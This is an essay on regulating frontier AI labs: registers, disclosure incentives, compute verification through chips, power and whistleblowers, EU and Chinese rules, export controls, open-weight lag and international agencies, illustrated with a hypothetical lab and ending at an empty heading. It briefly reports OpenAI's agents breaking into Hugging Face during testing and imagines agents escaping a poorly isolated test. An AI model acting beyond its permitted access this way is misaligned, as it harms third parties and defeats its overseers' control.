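California's officials seem to have concluded that disclosure is not enough. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and the power to shut down a model in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed a national register in 2023, was one of four outside experts who advised on them. The recommendations are not yet law, and Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do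 with them.

### When disclosure makes things worse

A duty to report what you know can discourage you from finding out. Americans who sell an older house must tell the buyer about any lead paint they know of, but they don't have to test for it. A seller who suspects lead may therefore prefer not to check.

AI labs can face the same choice, because the state laws require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability, and that reporting it would cost $80 million in lost business and delays. The test then has an expected cost of $16 million, on top of the cost of running it. Alder would still run it if it expected to save more than that by fixing the problem early. Otherwise it might choose a test less likely to reveal a problem. Legislators could remove much of the incentive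 to avoid risky tests by making a minimum set mandatory. Keeping the results confidential would also reduce the cost of reporting them, but it would reduce public pressure too.

Fining labs for breaking their own promises has a similar drawback, because it gives them a reason to make vague ones. "We will test every new model for hacking ability before any employee uses it" is a useful promise, but Alder could be fined for breaking it. Its lawyers would be more comfortable with "we will test models at appropriate times". California would then have trouble proving that Alder had broken its framework, and outsiders would learn less from reading it. The proposed state standards would help because a lab could not lower them by rewriting its framework.

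Investigations can discourage people inside a lab from putting concerns in writing. According to The Next Web, Alabama's subpoena asked OpenAI for the name of everyone who had raised a safety concern. Investigators have good reason to want to speak to those people, but an engineer who expects to be named in a legal document may raise the next concern aloud instead of in writing, leaving no record for managers or investigators. Asking for the concerns first, and for names only where necessary, would discourage written reports less.

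Disclosure may also make people feel freer to behave badly. In an experiment described in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They suggested about $20 on average when they kept this secret and about $24 when they disclosed it. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up the difference, so disclosure left them worse off. The experiment involved small sums and no lasting reputations, so a lab may behave differently. But managers at a lab that has published a warning about its model could also feel that customers have accepted the risk, and release the model sooner.

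## Would declarations expose a lab that wants to stay hidden?

Disclosure can change how a lab behaves only if the lab files something, and the labs that most need watching have the strongest reasons not to. A company that sells its models, hires openly and raises money from investors gains little by hiding, but a group training a model to steal from banks would ruin its plan by describing it to officials. A register would therefore probably list mostly careful companies that were already easy to find.

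Declarations could even do harm, because officials busy with Alder's paperwork have less time to look for undeclared labs, and ministers may assume that a tidy list is complete.

A hidden lab might not be breaking current law, which strengthens the objection. New York's register covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a secret project that sells nothing has no revenue. More ambitious schemes have a similar gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that would produce trustworthy records of what AI chips have done, but acknowledges that the devices could reveal nothing about wholly secret facilities where they aren't installed.

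### What a declaration adds

Supporters of registration want a baseline that officials can compare with other evidence, since they don't expect a hidden lab to declare itself. Suppose the law made companies declare every site with more than 10,000 AI chips, and an inspector found an undeclared site with 20,000. Failing to declare the site would be an offence, whatever the owner was training there. Declaring it but claiming it held 12,000 chips would also be an offence.

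Honest declarations also narrow the search. If satellite images show 100 large data centres and companies have declared 90 of them, officials have ten left to ask about.

New York's form would not help in this way. It has no entry for computing sites, so finding a secret data centre would not show that anything on the form was false.

A well-known company could also register properly but conceal one project, much as OpenAI allegedly kept most of its incidents from the public. Investigators can question a known company's suppliers, landlords and former employees, so the objection is much weaker in this case.

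### Dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program is probably the closest existing model for a detailed register of labs. It covers dozens of pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Congress passed the law behind it in 2002, after anthrax spores posted to journalists and senators killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked at one of the best-known labs in the country.

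To register, a laboratory must describe its facilities, the agents it will hold, and what work it plans to do and where. It must also name everyone who will have access, and the FBI checks their records. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which the laboratory normally has to renew every three years. The laboratory also needs permission to send an agent to another laboratory, so officials have a record of both sender and recipient.

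Keeping all this current takes constant work. In 2024, officials approved 960 amendments, 794 of which added, changed or removed a description of the research.

At the end of that year, the register covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. The FBI's checks had identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. Officials carried out 196 inspections and did not suspend or revoke any registration, but they told the FBI about 14 security matters. Nine of these concerned missing material. One laboratory later found what it had lost, and the other eight cases resulted from bad record-keeping. For 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) counted 164 final inspection reports and two findings that required immediate action, in a year when a 43-day funding lapse limited its work.

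These figures don't measure what is missing from the register, because officials made the 196 visits to laboratories that had already registered. The figures may suggest that registered laboratories are careful, but two accidental discoveries are better evidence of what a register can miss.

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration scientist clearing out a cold room in Maryland found unclaimed cardboard boxes holding 327 glass vials. Six were labelled as smallpox virus, which only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have. Scientists later grew live virus from two of the vials. A review by the FDA (2016) dated the collection to between 1946 and 1964 and found that the agency had not made a complete inventory when the world eradicated smallpox in 1980, or when the select agent rules took effect in 2003.

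Nobody seems to have been hiding the vials. Their owners had left, and no single person was responsible for the room. Such cases are fairly common. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported at least 100 cases since 2003 in which an organisation found a select agent it was not registered to hold. That is about five a year, counting only material somebody found and reported.

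An honest declaration can therefore be wrong. An AI lab could likewise overlook a copy of its model weights that a former researcher left on a server. The register did help once the smallpox vials turned up, because staff had a designated official to call and a registered laboratory where they could lock them up. The FBI and the CDC learned of the vials about six hours after the scientist opened the boxes, which was still too slow, according to the FDA's review.

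The other discovery involved people with much stronger reasons to avoid attention. In December 2022, a building inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside were about 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of diseases such as HIV. *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says the operators had bought pathogens from respected American laboratories. No rule required the sellers to check who the buyers were, because the pathogens were not select agents.

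It is still unclear whether the Reedley lab should have registered. The CDC said it had no evidence of select agents there, but the committee complained that the agency had refused to test any samples, even though many vials were unlabeled or labeled in code. In May 2026, a federal court convicted the operator of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID tests and lying to the FDA. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens (ABC30, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*, 2026). The court had still not sentenced him in late October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026).

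The Reedley case supports the objection, since the lab didn't register and wasn't found through the register. But I think the more useful lesson is that if sellers had needed permission to ship those pathogens, as they do for select agents, officials might have noticed an unlicensed company buying them well before the hose led to the lab's discovery.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on topics including high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part from 1987 while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme had tens of thousands of staff, many of them at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

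The declarations did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, because no one had the right to check them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed it when he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in early 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme's existence the following year.

An earlier Soviet lie shows how independent records can help. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American team interviewed the victims' families and plotted where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, which fitted an airborne leak of spores but not contaminated meat. But researchers could not visit the city to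 gather this evidence until more than a decade after the deaths.

### Iraq and North Korea

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then check it. Before 1991, however, the inspectors mostly went where governments had declared material. In Iraq, they visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. Iraqi scientists were trying to make material for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at several secret sites.

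The inspectors were checking whether Iraq's declared uranium was where Iraq said it was, and it was. They uncovered what Iraq had not declared only after it lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Even then, Iraq's first declaration left out its work on enriching uranium.

Iraq is in some ways stronger evidence against registration than the Soviet Union, because officials there had both declarations and inspections and still missed hidden work. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, approved in 1997 and now in force in more than 140 countries. Governments that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, related research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.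 They can also take swabs that pick up tiny traces of uranium.

Every extra declaration creates another chance to find an inconsistency. For example, a country that makes parts for enrichment machines but declares no enrichment plant would need to explain what the parts are for.

North Korea had already provided the best evidence for this approach. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. The agency's samples suggested several separations. Inspectors asked to see two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared work, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It still tested a bomb in 2006. Catching a false declaration gives governments early warning, but they still have to decide how to respond.

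### What AI projects leave behind

Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria, because it takes specialised equipment from a few suppliers, a great deal of electricity and skilled staff.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder could probably be traced too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as Alder would need for its Ohio site, if each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. Most untraced chips are probably doing ordinary work for owners whom researchers can't identify from public information. The paper concludes that hiding a site with 100,000 chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's leading model in 2023) would be difficult, but that nobody can completely rule it out.

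A hidden lab's electricity use could also expose it. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), 20,000 H100 chips would draw an average of 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes, and satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would need about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations. A lab that wanted to train a frontier model on such chips within half a year would therefore need a site that satellites could detect, though images of the building and its cooling equipment wouldn't show who was using the chips or why.

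This advantage will shrink if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 32 megawatts today would then need about 11 next year and less than 4 the year after. Training the most capable models will probably remain visible, because leading labs tend to use efficiency gains for larger training runs. But a model as dangerous as today's best could eventually come from a site that looks like any other small data centre.

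Copied weights are much harder to find. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model or training it a little further takes a tiny fraction of the computing that went into making it. There may be no large purchase or new power line to notice, and perhaps no colleague who could report it.

Researchers who design checks mostly leave small projects out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would exclude computing that could not support a large training run, partly to spare people with ordinary computers. That is sensible, but it means a small project could stay hidden. A register of sites won't reveal a stolen model on somebody's drive, so governments have to rely on good security at the labs that hold the weights and on review before an open-weight release.

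### Which records could confirm a declaration?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for officials. They need to confirm that a lab used its declared computing as it says, and to look for computing that it did not declare. The undeclared computing could be in a secret building, or it could be spare time on known chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could work largely independently of one another. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. The hardware methods need a lot more research before officials could trust them against a determined cheat, but the other three could start fairly soon.

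A government checking companies on its own territory has an easier task than countries checking each other's compliance with an agreement, because it can order suppliers and power companies to hand over their records.

| Source | What it could confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip sales** | About how many chips a company has received | Where the chips are now and whether they are running |
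| **Cloud accounts** | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | What the customer did with them |
| **Electricity use** | About how much computing a known site could be doing | Whether it was training a model or answering customers |
| **Whistleblowers** | What the work was for, and what managers knew | Whether the account is complete and accurate |
| **Inspections** | Whether the chips and logs at a site match the declaration | What happens at sites that officials don't know about |

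These sources are most useful in combination, and only when they are really independent. The power company's bills are a better check on Alder than Corvid's rental records, because Corvid owns part of Alder.

Of the sources in the table, only whistleblowers could readily explain a project's purpose, and a large project has more potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 5 percent for five people and about 87 percent for 200.

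The Soviet programme is a reason not to rely too heavily on this formula. Thousands of people knew about it, yet it stayed largely secret for well over a decade. Their decisions to keep quiet were not independent, because they all feared the same police and many thought the work was patriotic. An engineer at an American company has less to fear, but confidentiality agreements, valuable shares and loyalty to colleagues could still keep a whole team quiet. Baker and colleagues also think it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

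### When the numbers don't match

Suppose Alder files the full form, and the law also requires chip makers to report large deliveries. Alder declares a peak of 10^20 operations per second at its Ohio site, all of which it rents from Corvid. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is 100,000 chips. The chip maker reports delivering 130,000 to Corvid for the Ohio site.

The official first works out whether the gap matters. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations, enough to train an undeclared frontier model, in about 96 days. So the official writes to Corvid, which gives these answers.

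| Corvid's explanation | Chips | How the official could check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Spares, and faulty chips sent back** | 4,000 | The chip maker's repair and return records |
| **Delivered but still in boxes** | 11,000 | A visit to the warehouse |
| **Moved to another site for a different customer** | 12,000 | That customer's contract and bills |
| **No explanation yet** | 3,000 | Serial numbers at the next inspection |

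The power company's records show an average draw of 163 megawatts. If each chip accounts for 1.6 kilowatts, as estimated for H100s, 100,000 chips should draw about 160 megawatts and 130,000 about 208. The extra chips are therefore probably not running in Ohio. This fits Corvid's story but doesn't prove where they are.

If the explanations prove true, 3,000 chips are still missing. They would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, so the official can reasonably leave them until the next inspection. If the other customer does not exist, 15,000 chips are missing. Those could do the same work in a little over six months, so the official should try to find them straight away.

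Most mismatches will probably have mundane causes, as the missing pathogens of 2024 did, so a letter is a better first step than a raid. But officials need a next step if the letter goes unanswered. American inspectors generally need a warrant when a business refuses to let them in, and a documented gap of 15,000 chips would help them get one. Baker and colleagues add that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation. Under such a rule, Corvid could not gain by keeping the warehouse locked, even if officials never learned what was inside.

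## What happens when labs and releases are in other countries?

An American inspector with a warrant could enter Corvid's warehouse in Ohio, but not a data centre in Beijing. Other governments have their own rules for AI labs, and the European Union applies its rules to foreign labs too.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of society-wide harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less computing if it is comparably capable, so a lab can't be sure of avoiding the rules by staying just under the threshold.

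The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells labs to estimate how much computing a run will use before it begins. If Alder meant to sell its model in Europe and settled its training plan on 1 February 2027, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before the run started, but it would not have to wait for an answer. No American law requires such advance notice.

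Alder would also have to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation includes the number of parameters, the amount of computing used and information about the training data. This is much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register and New York left out. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

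The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder could therefore owe $60 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first breach. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

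So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The act has two exemptions for research. One covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as a university's model for studying how languages change. The other generally covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

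The second exemption matters much more for frontier labs. Uuk notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it was unclear how the law applied because the models were still in testing. OpenAI had not meant the test to reach the real world. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The act may also not cover a model that a lab uses only internally. American states go further by asking for quarterly summaries that cover internal use.

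### China

Since March 2022, China has required companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing must include the company's name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and the company's own safety assessment. This is ordinary registration, but it covers far more companies than the American laws do. A company whose video app ranks clips has to file in China, for example, while New York requires only large frontier developers to file.

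A second duty is closer to licensing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service of this kind has had to carry out a security assessment. In practice, officials test the model, and the company waits for a filing number before it launches. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August. By the end of 2024, the regulator had cleared 302 services.

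A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets the tests a model must pass. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. A second set contains questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. A third set contains questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of them, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

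These are published pass marks, which the American vetting of summer 2026 lacked. But they mostly measure the content of a model's answers, and the first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. An American law with the same test would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

The 2023 rules don't apply to companies and research institutes that offer no service to the public in mainland China. As written, they seem to let a Chinese lab publish a model's weights on a foreign website without an assessment, even if the lab would need one to launch a chatbot at home.

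| | US state laws | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What brings a developer under the rules** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | A public service that can shape opinion |
| **First notice of a new model** | By the time of release | Within two weeks of knowing it will pass the threshold | Before public launch |
| **Can officials test the model?** | Only if the lab agrees, or through an ordinary investigation | Yes | Yes, in practice |
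| **Can officials stop a release?** | No | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing the model | Yes, by withholding the filing number |
| **Use inside the lab** | Quarterly risk summaries | Mostly exempt | Exempt |

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

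The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. Exporting a large model's core technology would require a licence if the model used at least 10^26 training operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for ability. These thresholds come from *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article. Unlike a fixed computing threshold, the top-ten rule would keep up with the field without being rewritten, but it would depend heavily on whose ranking officials used.

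The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. As 荣 explains, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, even though both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is in the top ten, would also be exempt because anyone can download its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but the exemption doesn't apply because Baidu has not published the weights.

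The draft would therefore restrict only the models that foreigners can't download. That would make little sense for a safety review, but it suits a government trying to keep valuable technology from leaving the country through sales and takeovers. In April, Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

It is less clear how the rules would treat a new open-weight model. The exemption covers technology that is "already" public, and the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, so a lab might need a licence before it first uploaded a powerful model. If the final rules require one, China will have compulsory pre-release review of some open-weight models, which the United States does not have. If they don't, a lab could escape the controls by publishing its model, which would encourage open-weight releases.

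The Chinese government may want fewer such releases. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

### How soon can people download an equal?

The best estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models is probably in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which scores models released since 2024 on one scale of ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

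The figure of about three months grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The gap at release may be more useful to officials, because it measures the time between when an ability first went on sale to the public and when it became free to download. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that gap was 64 days.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers prepare their models for tests they can see, so scores on well-known benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. Raschka adds that labs may have reached each score earlier with models they kept private.

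Officials worry most about AI models' ability to hack. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says an American lab found in September that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, reports a slightly longer lag, but by either estimate defenders had roughly half a year to prepare.

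American businesses already run Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They are also hard to trace, because a company can download one, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy.

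The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have suppliers list the AI components in their products. Officials could learn from such a list what AI Americans are using, which they could not learn from a register of American developers. But these rules would affect only people who obey them. The report also describes attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

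### What can a national review still achieve?

Suppose Alder plans to launch its flaw-finding model on 1 November 2027, but officials test it in October and block it permanently. If a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable model 64 days after the planned launch, anyone can download it on 4 January 2028. The block will have kept the ability from the public for about two months.

Those two months are still useful if people prepare, and the time available depends on when officials first learn of the ability. If they learn from the review on 2 October, they have 94 days before the foreign release. With a seven-day capability report, like the one in the House bill of June 2026, they would know on 19 July and have 169 days. For preparing, the early report is more useful than the power to block. Officials who test the best closed models can see what criminals will be able to download a few months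 later and warn software makers and hospitals in time.

This assumes that the Chinese lab would have published on 4 January whatever happened to Alder's model, which may be wrong. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. A lab can't do this until it has access to the model. If the Chinese lab needed Alder's model to finish its own, a 30-day delay for Alder could delay the copy by up to 30 days, and a block could delay it for much longer. How much Chinese progress depends on copying is therefore one of the main uncertainties about what an American review can do. The chairmen think much of it does, but they are also arguing for tougher policy on China. Labs that publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, plainly do a great deal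 of original work.

Governments could also regulate the companies that host the best open models, which are too large for most amateurs to run at home. A model with 2 trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes, so just loading it takes 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few amateurs have that many, so most would use a hosting company. The US government could require American hosts to keep safeguards on the most dangerous open models, or to wait 30 days before offering a new one. This would hinder a beginner in the United States, but not a foreign spy agency or a gang that rents computers abroad. It would also stop working once a model small enough for a laptop had the same abilities.

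Foreign releases don't weaken the case for reviews meant to prevent accidents. If Alder's agents might break out of a badly isolated test, officials can reduce the danger by making Alder isolate the test better, regardless of which models people can download from China. A review of internal use could therefore keep most of its value even if the gap between open and closed models disappeared.

### Accepting each other's reviews

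Under mutual recognition, a lab would submit its model to one authority, and other countries would accept the result. Mutual recognition already exists in drug regulation, where since 2019 the United States and the EU have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people.

If three countries shared one 30-day review instead of each running its own in turn, labs would wait 30 days rather than 90. Small countries would gain access to tests that they could not afford to run. Governments haven't agreed to anything like this for AI models, but some have taken a first step. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish the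 non-sensitive results in a standard format so that readers can compare them. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

The strongest objection is that every country would depend on the weakest reviewer. Aviation authorities around the world largely accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and then two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. European officials insisted on their own review before they let the model fly again. A lab could make the problem worse by choosing the country with the easiest review.

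Governments could reduce this risk by sharing test results while each making its own final decision. But the most useful results are often the most secret. The NSA's threshold for a model's hacking ability is classified, so a French official might learn that a model had passed an American review without learning what the test was.

### An agency like the IAEA

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country would regulate its own labs, at first requiring them to give notice of large training runs, and perhaps later to get approval. The agency would check that national rules met a common standard and would eventually audit data centres. It would also help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear power.

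The main incentive to join would be access to the most advanced AI chips, which countries could import under a companion agreement only if the agency had certified their rules. The threat of denying access would be credible because so few companies make these chips. Belfield points out that each controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies.

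This incentive is weakest for China, which has the most advanced labs outside the United States. Washington already withholds the best chips from China to keep American labs ahead. Offering them in return for inspections would give up part of that lead, but without the offer China would have little reason to let inspectors in. China is also developing its own chips, so the offer will probably be worth less each year. Belfield acknowledges that the plan also assumes dangerous models will keep needing huge, visible data centres, and that it would be much less attractive if better methods, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

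An agency would also need the right to visit undeclared sites, since Iraq hid its nuclear work from inspectors who saw mainly what it had declared.

Political support for an agency is growing, though not yet in the countries that matter most. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. No American or Chinese leader signed, and President Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk. But the United States and China also set up a dialogue in September, along with a channel for reporting advanced AI incidents to each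 other, according to AsiaOne.

### A treaty to limit research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wants governments to stop its development until they know how to make it safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. Governments would track AI chips and move them to monitored sites. The treaty would also limit research, because better training methods could undermine the computing limit.

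MIRI argues that countries should join the treaty because a superintelligence built too early could kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. On that view, a country loses nothing by stopping as long as its rivals stop too, and the treaty's inspections are meant to reassure it that they have. Countries that refused would face pressure, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions. A leader who thinks the danger is small would see joining as giving up an enormous economic and military advantage.

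The most serious problem, even for governments that accept the danger, is that the treaty depends on its limits on research, which are the hardest part to check. Even a training run of 10^24 operations is small enough that a hundred H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed could finish it in about 290 days. They would use about 160 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to detect, so governments would have to find the site by tracking chips. Research is even harder to detect, because a researcher can work out a new method with a notebook and a few chips.

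MIRI argues that relatively few people have the skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could keep track of them with fairly unintrusive checks. Scher leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. That may be the harder problem, because inspectors would have to tell a forbidden idea from an ordinary one in thousands of conversations, files and experiments. Even good checks would only detect hidden work, and would not stop a country that openly left the treaty.

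The draft allows governments to start with much less. Its first stage consists of confidence-building and transparency measures, which could include governments telling each other about large training runs. The American and Chinese governments could use their new incident channel for this, but each would first need a way to find out what its own labs were training.

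## What would the schemes cost, and who would bear the cost?

The US government's last plan for finding out what American labs were training was a Commerce Department proposal in the Federal Register (2024). The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and expected between zero and 15 companies to be covered. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. At $300 an hour, that would cost each company about $100,000 a year.

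The estimate may be low. Each quarter, a company would have listed the large training runs and computing clusters it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent detailed questions, with no fixed limit on what it could ask. A company that stopped this work would still have had to confirm, for seven more quarters, that it had nothing to report. But even if the cost were ten times the estimate, Alder would earn enough to pay it in about four and a half hours.

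### Staff time and fees

There is no comparable estimate for the state laws. Their largest cost is probably the safety framework, which takes engineers and managers as well as lawyers to write. Lawyers quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* warned companies not to leave the framework until the last week, but thought a lab already complying with California's law would be "most of the way there" in New York. One of them, Marian Waldmann Agarwal, said companies usually build one programme to meet about 90 percent of their duties everywhere, then add what each place requires. The second and third state laws should therefore cost a lab much less than the first.

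Agarwal expected New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to be hard to meet, because a company may still be working out what happened. The engineers who can explain an incident are also the ones trying to stop it. The law makes this easier by requiring little at first. According to the New York State Senate, the report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the lab can amend it later. New York may also accept a report made under an equivalent federal standard, if one is created, as long as the lab sends the state a copy.

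New York's register costs taxpayers little, because large developers pay for the office that runs it. The statute requires the department to divide the cost "pro rata" but does not specify the basis. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers filed, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If the department instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, Alder would pay less than $40,000, because Google's parent company alone earns more than 100 times as much.

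Some of the cost will reach customers. Bradford Newman, another lawyer in the article, expects developers and the businesses that buy their models to negotiate over who pays if a model breaks the rules. He also predicts lawsuits over insurance. A small company that builds a product on Alder's model could therefore need legal advice about the law even though the law doesn't cover the company.

### Lost time

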